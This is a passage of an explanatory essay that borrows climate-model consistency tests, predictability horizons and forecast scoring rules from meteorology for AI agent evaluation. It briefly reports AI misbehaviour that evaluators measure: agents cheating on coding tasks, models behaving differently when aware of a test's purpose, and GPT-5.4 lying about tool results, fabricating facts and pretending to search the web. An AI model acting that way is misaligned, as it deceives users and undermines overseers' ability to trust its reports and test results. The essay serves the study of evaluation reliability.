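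Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced that judgement with a statistical test:

1. On a trusted machine, they ran the model 151 times for one simulated year. The runs differed only in a random change to the initial air temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴, close to the size of a rounding error.
2. For each run, they calculated the global annual averages of 120 variables, such as cloud cover and rainfall.
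3. Many of these variables rise and fall together, so they converted them into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the variables, and kept the first 50.
4. On the new machine, they made three runs. A component fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
5. The new machine fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

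The last rule prevents most false alarms. With a normal distribution, a component lands outside two standard deviations in 4.55% of runs, even when nothing is wrong. The chance r = 0.0455 of failing once becomes

3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

for failing at least twice in three runs. With 50 independent components, the chance that three or more do so is about 0.4%, close to the 0.5% that Baker and colleagues aimed for.

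They tried the test on changes for which they knew what the result should be. Five changes that shouldn't affect the climate, such as using a different compiler (the program that translates the code for the machine), all passed. Of 11 changes to the model's physical settings that experts expected to matter, 10 failed, with between 9 and 45 failing components. The one that passed was a change to horizontal diffusion, which mainly affects extremes such as heavy rainfall and barely alters global averages.

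Of nine other machine set-ups, six passed and three failed narrowly, with four or five failing components. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of the failing machines, it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so a result near the threshold is weak evidence either way. The method has still found real faults. An early version exposed an error in the cloud code that appeared on only one type of machine, and a later version found mistakes in new sea-ice code that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged.

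The test rejects harmless changes when the reference ensemble has too little spread, and misses real bugs when it has too much. In *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) made small code changes that should pass the test, and recommended an ensemble that also captures the variation from accepted changes to code and compilers.

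A later version needs only nine time steps, about five simulated hours, and uses about a seventieth of the computing time per run. Milroy, Baker and colleagues found in *Nine time steps* that it almost always agreed with the one-year test. It also detected the diffusion change that the one-year test had missed, but it flagged some changes that don't matter in the long run, such as a different random number generator. They recommend starting with the quick test and running the one-year test only if it fails.

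In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) adapted the quick test to a second atmospheric model and moved that model to a new computing cluster. The new cluster could multiply and add in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. With this feature off, 0.1% of the possible three-run tests failed, compared with 88% when it was on. The test can't determine which version is correct, but the result shows that a difference in rounding can change the distribution of results as well as the path of each run, at least in a climate model.

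### A consistency test for an evaluation on new hardware

An agent evaluation could use the same design. If the agent samples its tokens at random, different seeds provide the variation, so the evaluator doesn't need to add tiny errors. At temperature 0 on a batch-invariant server, identical reruns would have no spread unless the environment varied, so any difference on the new machine would count as a failure. The evaluator would then have to vary something harmless to get a useful spread for comparison.

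Suppose a laboratory has made 20 passes over 500 tasks on its old machines, with an average score of 60 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It makes three passes on the new machines with the same model, prompts and scaffold. If the hardware makes no difference, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of

1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/3) ≈ 0.93 points

Allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation, the limit on the gap is 1.9 points for a 5% false-alarm rate and 2.9 points for the climate test's 0.5% rate. An average of 57.5 on the new machines would fail under the first limit and pass under the second, so the laboratory should choose its limit before looking at the results.

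Passing the test doesn't show that the machines are equivalent. If the new average is 59.5, the 95% interval for the hardware's effect runs from 2.4 points lower to 1.4 points higher. This rules out a loss of 3 points but not a loss of 1. The laboratory needs to decide how large a shift would matter and run enough passes to rule it out.

The overall score can also hide changes that cancel, much as global averages hid the change in extreme rainfall, so it helps to look at results on single tasks. If the hardware makes no difference, the probability that a task succeeds in all 20 old runs and fails in all three new ones is at most 1 in 1,771, because there are 1,771 ways to choose three runs from 23. Among 500 tasks, fewer than 0.3 would show this pattern on average, so finding two or three would be a good reason to look for a cause, such as a missing package or a stricter memory limit.

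The laboratory should also compare other measures, including crashes, time-outs, tool calls per run and the number of unsafe actions. Ten independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A rule like the climate modellers', which requires several measures to fail repeatedly, avoids this. But copying their full method would take many agent runs, because principal component analysis requires more reference runs than variables. Twenty passes would support fewer than 20 measures, and 151 passes over 500 tasks would take 75,500 agent runs.

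A first check that needs less compute could follow the nine-step version and test the model before trajectories have time to separate. The laboratory would feed saved trajectories through the model on both sets of machines and compare the probabilities at each token. Differences larger than those between ordinary batch sizes on the old machines would suggest that the arithmetic had changed. Unlike the climate modellers, the laboratory would still need the full passes even if it found no such differences, because this check would miss a slower processor that makes agents run out of time.

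## Predictability horizons in weather and in agent runs

Weather forecasts become less accurate at longer lead times, until they are no better than the long-run average for the place and season. The lead time at which this happens is called the predictability horizon. Better observations extend the horizon, but perhaps only up to a point. Evaluators similarly need to know how long two agent runs that start out the same will stay alike, and whether more exact arithmetic would keep them alike for longer.

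### Lorenz's two results

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the butterfly effect Edward Lorenz had in mind was one he had described in a 1969 paper. It is more extreme than the effect in his 1963 system of three equations, which popular accounts treat as the source of the idea.

In the 1963 system errors grow exponentially, but a forecaster can still see as far ahead as desired by making the starting error small enough. If the error starts at d₀, grows at a rate λ and ruins the forecast when it reaches D, the horizon is

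T = (1/λ) ln(D / d₀)

Halving the starting error d₀ extends the predictability horizon by ln 2 / λ, one error-doubling time, however small d₀ already is. If errors double every two days, cutting the starting error a thousandfold extends the horizon by about 20 days.

The 1969 paper deals with systems that have many scales of motion. In the atmosphere, errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies within each cloud double faster still. These small errors spread to larger scales and eventually spoil the forecast of the whole system. A forecaster who removes the larger errors is left with smaller ones that grow more quickly.

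Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and makes good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but if errors at the next scale down double twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

On this argument, no improvement short of perfection can extend a forecast past 14 days. The limit depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If each halving gained 90% as much as the one before, the same sum would come to 70 days, and if the gains didn't shrink, there would be no limit. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid flow have a finite limit of this kind.

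### The two-week estimate and its challengers

The familiar two-week figure predates the 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model and extrapolated from there.

In June 2026, Selz and Craig tested this more directly in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They ran a physics-based model with starting errors between 100% and 0.1% of their present size. Down to about 10%, each reduction extended the horizon at a steady rate, as in Lorenz's 1963 system. Below that, the gains shrank and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, as the 1969 argument suggests.

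That number depends on the threshold chosen. Selz and Craig ended the forecast when the spread in high-altitude winds reached a quarter of its final level. The number also depends on the quantity being forecast. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which shows the large-scale weather pattern. The horizon is one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one to two days for local rainfall.

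Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For past dates, they used hindsight to adjust the starting state until the forecast followed what the atmosphere had done. Over 732 forecasts, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set with longer adjustment windows, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody could have found these starting states in advance, but Vonich and Hakim argued that their existence implies that the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least that long.

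The adjusted starting states might, however, have been cancelling GraphCast's errors instead of describing the atmosphere more accurately. When a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, used the same starting states, its four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 79%, and adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%. This strengthens the concern, because if either change works about equally well, a good fit can't show which kind of error it has removed. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

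AI models are also doubtful evidence about the limit because small errors behave differently in them than in the atmosphere. None of the six that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, smaller starting errors always extended the predictability horizon. GraphCast's apparent limit of about 15 days came from numerical noise. In two other models, the fast early growth of errors disappeared when the model ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

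Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame coarse training data, which leaves out the small, fast motions where errors grow most quickly. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, which made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. They grew much faster in the 1-hour version, whose forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A model that forecasts well can therefore still give a wrong estimate of how far ahead forecasting is possible. The two-week estimate rests mainly on physics-based models for now, and it still looks like the best available.

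### Path and statistics

Forecasters can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but they can safely predict that January will be colder than July. The first prediction would be about the path the atmosphere takes (its weather), and the second is about its statistics (its climate).

A simulation that can't predict the exact path of a system can still be informative about its statistics. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some blew up, drifted away from realistic values or lost the seasons. The stable ones produced different weather from each starting state. Such a run isn't useful for forecasting a particular day in the eleventh month, but it is reasonable to test whether the run still has a winter.

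A benchmark score is a statistic in this sense. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, its expected score is the average of the pᵢ and doesn't depend on the details of any one trajectory. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, runs at temperature 0 typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, yet the scores of whole passes remained predictable, with a standard deviation of less than two points.

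The result of one run is closer to weather. If an agent has an even chance of fixing the login bug, knowing that probability exactly doesn't help predict whether the next run will succeed. An evaluator's claim determines how much of the path they need to predict. Statistics are enough to support a claim about how often an agent cheats, but claiming that a rerun will show the same cheating at step 40 requires predicting the path.

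### A horizon for agents

By analogy, the predictability horizon of an agent on a task can be defined as the step after which two runs that started out the same are no more alike than two independently sampled runs. Measuring it takes two sets of pairs. In the first set, both runs of a pair use the same seed and settings, so that only rounding separates them at the start. In the second, each run has its own seed. Let A(t) be the average likeness of the runs in the first set at step t, and B(t) the average likeness in the second. The horizon is the step after which

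A(t) − B(t)

stays at zero or, since both are noisy estimates, below a small margin fixed in advance. Both sets need the same temperature, because some agents behave quite differently at temperature 0. The tools and machines should be the same too.

In an ordinary evaluation every run has its own seed, so the predictability horizon is zero by definition. The horizon matters when evaluators share seeds on purpose, for example to compare two versions of a scaffold. A shared seed cancels some of the noise in the comparison until the runs reach the horizon, after which paired runs are no better than unrelated ones.

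Evaluators can measure likeness at four levels, and each needs its own baseline:

| Level | What to compare | Why unrelated runs may agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The share of matching tokens, after lining up the two texts | Common phrases and code |
| Actions | Whether both runs make the same tool call | Most runs open the same few files |
| Strategy | Whether a judge assigns both runs to the same plan | The task has one obvious approach |
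| Outcome | Whether both runs pass or both fail | The task is very easy or very hard |

The baseline, the rate at which unrelated runs agree, matters most for outcomes. Two unrelated runs on task i have the same result with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², where pᵢ is the agent's probability of success. For an agent that fixes the login bug 95% of the time, the baseline is 90.5%, so 90% agreement between paired runs would not show a lasting connection between them. If the agent succeeded half the time, the baseline would be 50%, and the same agreement would show a strong connection. Each run has only one outcome, so the evaluator has to compare tasks of different lengths to find the length beyond which paired runs agree no more often than unrelated ones.

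The horizons should usually get longer from the top of the table to the bottom, because different wordings can lead to the same command, different commands can belong to the same plan, and different plans can both pass the tests. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports an example from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered once in BF16 and once in FP16. The two answers matched token for token on only 26.2% of the problems, but the test results matched on 97.6%.

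Agreement of 97.6% is well above what unrelated runs would produce. Under the rule that Wang found for how success rates vary across a benchmark, unrelated runs of a model with an average score μ agree on a fraction 1 − μ(1 − μ) of tasks. The model solves about half of the problems, so that fraction is 75% here. The outcomes were therefore still closely connected after most of the texts had diverged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model's answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of questions, which leaves 81% agreement. Wang's rule never gives less than 75%, so on those problems the runs agreed little more often than unrelated runs would.

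These were single answers. For agents, the closest evidence is Khatchadourian's data-repair test, in which three runs reached the same decision far more often than they called the same tools in the same order. This result is consistent with the expected order of the horizons, but the test had no baseline of unrelated runs, so it can't show where any horizon lies. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the point where two runs first diverge. The runs start to become less similar there, which may be long before the horizon.

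The predictability horizon measures repeatability and is unrelated to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon measures ability as the length of task, based on how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. An agent that solves day-long tasks by a different route each time would have a long time horizon and a short predictability horizon for its actions. An agent that fails at most tasks but makes the same mistake in every paired run could have the reverse.

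### What more precision buys

Lorenz's two results suggest different estimates of how much longer two runs would stay identical if a server used FP32 instead of BF16. FP32 keeps 16 more significant bits, so its rounding error is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

Suppose first that errors grow exponentially at a rate r per token, as in the 1963 system. Then T = (1/r) ln(D / d₀), and dividing d₀ by 2¹⁶ adds

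ln(2¹⁶) / r = 16 ln 2 / r ≈ 11.1 / r

tokens, or 16 doubling times. With r at 0.1 per token, that is 111 more tokens, whether the runs previously matched for 50 tokens or 5,000.

Weather models gain time from added precision in roughly this way. Vonich and Hakim found little benefit in adjusting starting states over windows longer than 14 days in 32-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit arithmetic, which has 29 more significant bits, they reached 32 days before running out of memory. GraphCast's errors double about once a day, so each extra bit could add up to a day, or up to 29 days in total.

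In the constant-h model, by contrast, errors don't build up and each token has the same small chance h of flipping. The median first divergence is then

n ≈ ln 2 / h

If h is proportional to the rounding error, switching to FP32 divides h by about 65,000 and multiplies the median number of tokens before two runs split by the same factor. A median of 100 tokens would become about 6.5 million.

A third possibility is that text generation has a finite limit on predictability, like the one in the 1969 argument. Extra precision would then eventually delay the split between runs by almost nothing, and FP32 runs might split only slightly later than BF16 runs.

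The flip account depends on near-ties becoming rarer in proportion to the margin. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, using 2.6 million tokens from three models. About 1% of positions had a logit margin below 0.1 and about 0.01% had one below 0.001, so reducing the threshold by a factor of 100 reduced the share of positions by about the same factor.

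They also measured how much the margin shifts when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. The median shift was 0.063 in BF16. In FP32, it was 0.000018 between Nvidia's A100 and L40S GPUs and 0.000036 in comparisons with the H100. The FP32 shifts are about 3,500 and 1,750 times smaller than the BF16 median, well short of the 65,000-fold difference in precision between the formats. One likely reason is that BF16 software usually computes long sums in FP32 and rounds only the results, whereas in FP32 rounding errors accumulate throughout the sum.

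These figures can be roughly tested against Yuan and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, where BF16 answers diverged after about 65 tokens on average. Yuan and colleagues used A100 and L40S GPUs, so the 3,500-fold reduction applies. The table below assumes answers of 4,000 tokens. For exponential growth, it also assumes that an error must grow from the last significant bit to the size of the numbers, which takes 8 doublings in BF16 and 24 in FP32.

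| Account | Average first divergence in FP32 | FP32 answers that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 195 tokens | Nearly all |
| Flips, 65,000 times rarer | 4.3 million tokens | 0.1% |
| Flips, 3,500 times rarer | 230,000 tokens | 1.7% |

Yuan and colleagues give two measured figures, 2.2% and 5.8%. Exponential growth clearly does not fit either figure, nor does a finite limit of a few hundred tokens. The flip account with the measured noise comes closest, though its prediction is still somewhat low.

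The FP32 answers that diverged matched for about 1,800 tokens on average. The 28-fold delay implied by this average understates how much higher precision delays divergence, because the average leaves out the great majority of answers, which ended before any token flipped. If a rare flip is equally likely anywhere in a 4,000-token answer, the flips that occur will come after about 2,000 tokens on average, however rare they are.

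Cooper and colleagues' own outputs support the same account. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of BF16 answers differed between GPU types. With FP32 calculations, seven combinations had no differences, and the highest rate was 0.51%. Their predictions of how many answers would diverge, based on the measured margins and shifts, were typically about 1.5 times the measured values, over a range from 0.08% to 100%.

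If these rates carry over to agents, FP32 would make exact repeats much more common. With an average first divergence of 230,000 tokens, about 80% of paired runs would match for 50,000 generated tokens if their tool results also matched. A changed web page or a slow command would probably make many of them diverge sooner. Cooper and colleagues also point out that flips remain possible at any level of precision, so a server that must never flip a token has to fix the order of its additions.

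### Runs that come back together

Two agent runs that diverge can still end with the same repair, as in the login example, because the agent has a task to finish and often gets feedback on its work. The atmosphere has no goal, so nothing steers two forecasts back to the same weather once they have separated.

Two agent runs can become less similar and then more similar again, which rarely happens with weather forecasts. An evaluator who stops at the first step where paired runs look unrelated may miss a later stage where they converge. The horizon has to be the last such step, so the evaluator must follow the runs to the end.

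Second, feedback also pulls unrelated runs together. If the tests lead nearly every run to the same repair, B(t) rises along with A(t), and the gap between them can close even though the result is predictable. A milder version of this occurs in desert weather, where the long-run average is already an excellent forecast for tomorrow and a detailed forecast can add little. A short horizon on a task can therefore mean that the result is either very uncertain or almost certain, so evaluators should report the baseline agreement, B(t), alongside the horizon.

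Feedback varies between tasks, and Rahman and colleagues' comparison of software and desktop tasks suggests that predictability horizons do too. If so, an agent's horizon on a well-tested coding benchmark would be a poor predictor of its horizon in a safety test that gives it no feedback on the behaviour in question.

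## Scoring evaluation reports as probability forecasts

An evaluation report describes past runs, but readers mostly want to know what the agent will do next. If the report includes a probability, they can treat it as a forecast and check it against later results. Meteorologists do this with scoring rules, which calculate a score from the stated probability and the outcome. Scored forecasts of AI behaviour are still rare, though OpenAI made a serious attempt in 2026.

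### What the report predicts

Suppose a report gives a 3% rate of cheating on a set of coding tasks like the login bug. This could be a forecast of a rerun by the same laboratory, of another laboratory's result, or of how often the agent will cheat for customers. The best number may differ in each case, because a rerun differs from the original only by chance, but another laboratory may use a different scaffold or memory limit, and customers bring tasks that no evaluator thought of.

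To make the forecast scorable, the evaluators would have to choose one of these targets and specify in advance the model version, the scaffold, the tasks, the judge that decides what counts as cheating, the number of new runs and the deadline for completing them.

Forecasting deployment from test results is the hardest of these. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so their test failure rates would have been too high as forecasts of deployment. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct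 and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

### Two scores for yes-or-no outcomes

Let p be the stated probability that a run contains misbehaviour, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores for one run are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better, and evaluators average them over all the runs. The first comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every category, "no rain" as well as "rain", so it gives exactly twice the modern value and ranges from 0 to 2.

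Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and state whatever scored best. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the only way to get the best expected score is to state what you believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory, but the proof for the Brier score takes only a few lines. If misbehaviour has a true probability q, the expected score is

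q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p < q and positive when p > q, so the minimum is again at p = q.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. An evaluator who believed that an agent cheats in 8% of runs would therefore get the best expected score by reporting that it never cheats.

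### The 3% and 10% reports

Two laboratories test the same agent. One reports a misbehaviour rate of 3% and the other reports 10%. An independent rerun then finds 8 cases in 100 runs. For the 3% report, the average Brier score is

0.08 × 0.97² + 0.92 × 0.03² = 0.0761

and the average logarithmic score is

−0.08 × ln 0.03 − 0.92 × ln 0.97 = 0.309

The table adds two other forecasts for comparison.

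| Stated rate | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0800 | Infinite |
| 3% | 0.0761 | 0.309 |
| 8% | 0.0736 | 0.279 |
| 10% | 0.0740 | 0.281 |

The 10% report scores better on both measures, but the Brier scores differ by less than 3% because nearly all of the Brier score is the unavoidable q(1 − q), which is 0.0736 here. The logarithmic scores differ by about 9%. The difference per run adds up to 2.74 over 100 runs, and e^2.74 is about 15, so 8 cases in 100 are about 15 times as likely if the rate is 10% as if it is 3%.

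The Brier score gets less informative as events get rarer. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs but the reported rate is once in 10,000, the error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.08%, compared with 18% for the expected logarithmic score. An evaluator who relied on the Brier score would hardly notice a tenfold error in the reported rate of a rare dangerous behaviour.

A stated rate of zero is a special case. A single instance of misbehaviour then brings a penalty of −ln 0, which is infinite, and no number of correct forecasts can make up for it. This seems harsh on an evaluator who saw no cases in 100 runs, but 100 clean runs don't show that something is impossible. The usual solution is to add half a case to each side before calculating the rate, which turns K cases in N runs into

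(K + ½) / (N + 1)

For no cases in 100 runs, this gives about 0.5%.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A single rate doesn't show how sure the evaluators are of it. A laboratory that found 3 cases in 100 runs and one that found 300 in 10,000 would both report 3%, though the first has much less evidence. The laboratories can show this difference by forecasting the number of cases in the rerun, with a probability for each possible count. If the rate is exactly 3%, the chance of finding 8 cases in 100 runs is 0.7%. If the forecast allows for the uncertainty left by only 100 original runs (starting from the same half-case assumption), that chance is 3.0%. If the rerun does find 8 cases, including this uncertainty lowers the laboratory's logarithmic penalty from 4.9 to 3.5.

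For benchmark scores, costs and other quantities on a scale, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They take every possible threshold, calculate the Brier score for the forecast that the result will be at or below it, and add these scores up with an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is now the observed result, F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and the term in braces is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble of m members x₁, …, x_m, the same score is

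CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the result, and the second gives credit for spread among the members.

Suppose a laboratory's five evaluation passes score 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, and it offers them as a forecast of another laboratory's score, which turns out to be 57. The five scores are on average 3 points from 57, and subtracting the credit for spread, 0.8, gives a CRPS of 2.2 points. A forecast of exactly 60 would have had a CRPS of 3, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. A wider ensemble of 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66 would have had a CRPS of 1.8. Had the second laboratory scored 60, the narrow ensemble would have done better, with a CRPS of 0.4 against 1.2 for the wide one.

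Forecasts of benchmark scores exist, but they usually don't include a spread. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's results from those of older models and a few of its own. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 with ten. Unlike the median error, the CRPS would reward a forecaster for giving less reliable predictions a wider spread.

With few members, the ensemble formula favours forecasts that are too narrow. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) shows this for the Brier score when p is the fraction of members in which an event occurs. If the true rate is 25%, an ensemble of two gets the best expected score when its members never show the event. With four members the best rate is 17%, and with eight it is 21%. The problem is worse for rare events. For a true rate of q, the best rate is zero whenever the number of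 members, m, is no more than 1/(2q). For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, this covers every ensemble of up to 50 runs. An evaluator whose set-up never triggered the behaviour would then score better on average than one whose set-up reproduced its real frequency.

The correction for the CRPS replaces 2m² with 2m(m − 1). In the example with five passes, the credit for spread rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the score falls from 2.2 to 2.0. For the Brier score, when the event occurs in i of m runs, the correction subtracts i(m − i) / (m²(m − 1)).

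Both corrections assume that the members are independent draws. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that when this assumption fails, the corrected CRPS can reward unreliable forecasts, sometimes more than the uncorrected one does. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) keeps the uncorrected version because its model doesn't produce independent members, and notes that the difference is small with about 50 members. The correction is a reasonable fit for agent runs with separate seeds, but not for passes that all ran on the same afternoon while the system was overloaded, because those passes share an error that their spread doesn't show.

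### Calibration, sharpness and skill

Calibration is another word for reliability, the property that weather centres test in their ensembles. Sharp forecasts are concentrated, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 or a narrow range of values. As with ensembles, the aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

Suppose the rerun of 100 runs consisted of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and all 8 cases of misbehaviour came from one task. A report giving 8% for every run would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.0736. A report giving 80% for the bad task and almost zero for the other nine would also be calibrated, but would have a better Brier score of about 0.016. It would also be far more useful to the developer, who would know where to look. Evaluators should therefore publish a probability for each task as well as an overall rate.

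Brier's data include forecasts that were informative but badly calibrated. In a set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher chance, but even when they gave it a chance of 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time.

Skill compares a forecast with a simple baseline. For a penalty whose best value is zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

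In another of Brier's examples, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Always forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30%, would have scored 0.42, so the skill was 55%. In an AI evaluation, a natural baseline is the previous model's rate. If that rate was 5% in the example with 8 cases in 100, the 10% report has a skill of 0.7% and the 3% report has a skill of −2%. Even a perfect estimate of the rate would have a skill of only 1.2%. For rare behaviour, a tiny skill score therefore doesn't mean the forecast was poor.

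Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are also generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of hedging disappears as the number of forecasts grows. Comparing average penalties by subtraction avoids the problem.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The closest thing to a scored evaluation report comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT:

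1. They took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about the results of tools.
4. The rate of each kind, with the half-case adjustment, became the forecast.
5. After the release, they ran the same grader on about 700,000 real conversations and scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score.

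The team registered the forecasts and the scoring method publicly before the release in March 2026. In April they replaced the forecasts with ones from an improved simulation, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Here are four of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
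| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The baseline forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation had a lower penalty than the baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty wasn't lower (p = 0.66). It did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline on 8 of 11. Across three releases, two of which the researchers analysed only in hindsight, it predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time.

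Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The simulation gave better estimates for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. An error of this size raises the expected penalty above its minimum by about 0.03% under the Brier score, which is too little to notice, and by about 23% under the logarithmic score.

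Even the logarithmic score mostly reflects the common behaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it added more to the total penalty than calculator hacking did. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a lower average penalty than the baseline. Williams and colleagues care more about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor, so outside the formal tests they mostly report how many times too high or too low each forecast was. A safety report should probably do the same for each behaviour, because an average can hide a large miss on a rare one.

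They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Outside researchers can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the typical error with that data was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data.

These forecasts cover single replies in a chat. Agent runs are harder to forecast because the tools' results have to be simulated too. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI employees. When that model had access to the original code and past tool results, another model could barely tell the simulated runs from the real ones. This is encouraging evidence of realism, but it doesn't show that forecasts for long agent runs would score well. OpenAI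 has continued to make estimates of this kind for chat, and its GPT-5.5 system card includes rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic.

### Too few outcomes

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts do best on average, but with few outcomes the worse forecast often scores better. If an agent's true rate is 8%, 100 new runs will contain five or fewer cases 18% of the time, and the 3% report then gets the better logarithmic score. On the Brier score, the 3% report also does better with six cases, so it scores better 30% of the time.

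Judging the evaluators takes more data than judging one report. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising a team of AI forecasters on 100 prediction-market questions and found no significant difference between any two after correcting for multiple comparisons. An evaluation team that publishes a few reports a year would take decades to collect 100 outcomes if each report counted as one outcome.

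Scoring many behaviours or tasks in each report helps, but less than it would if the forecast errors were independent. The 20 behaviours in OpenAI's study came from one model and one simulation, so a single fault in the simulation could make several forecasts wrong. For now, a scored report is better evidence about particular mistakes than about which laboratory forecasts best.

### When the target moves

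Companies often change a model or its instructions after testing. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, partly because of updates to the system prompt. A forecast therefore needs to state the dates it covers. Williams and colleagues used the two weeks starting seven days after the release. An evaluator could also keep a frozen copy of the tested model and score the forecast on that, to check whether the forecast was wrong or the product had changed.

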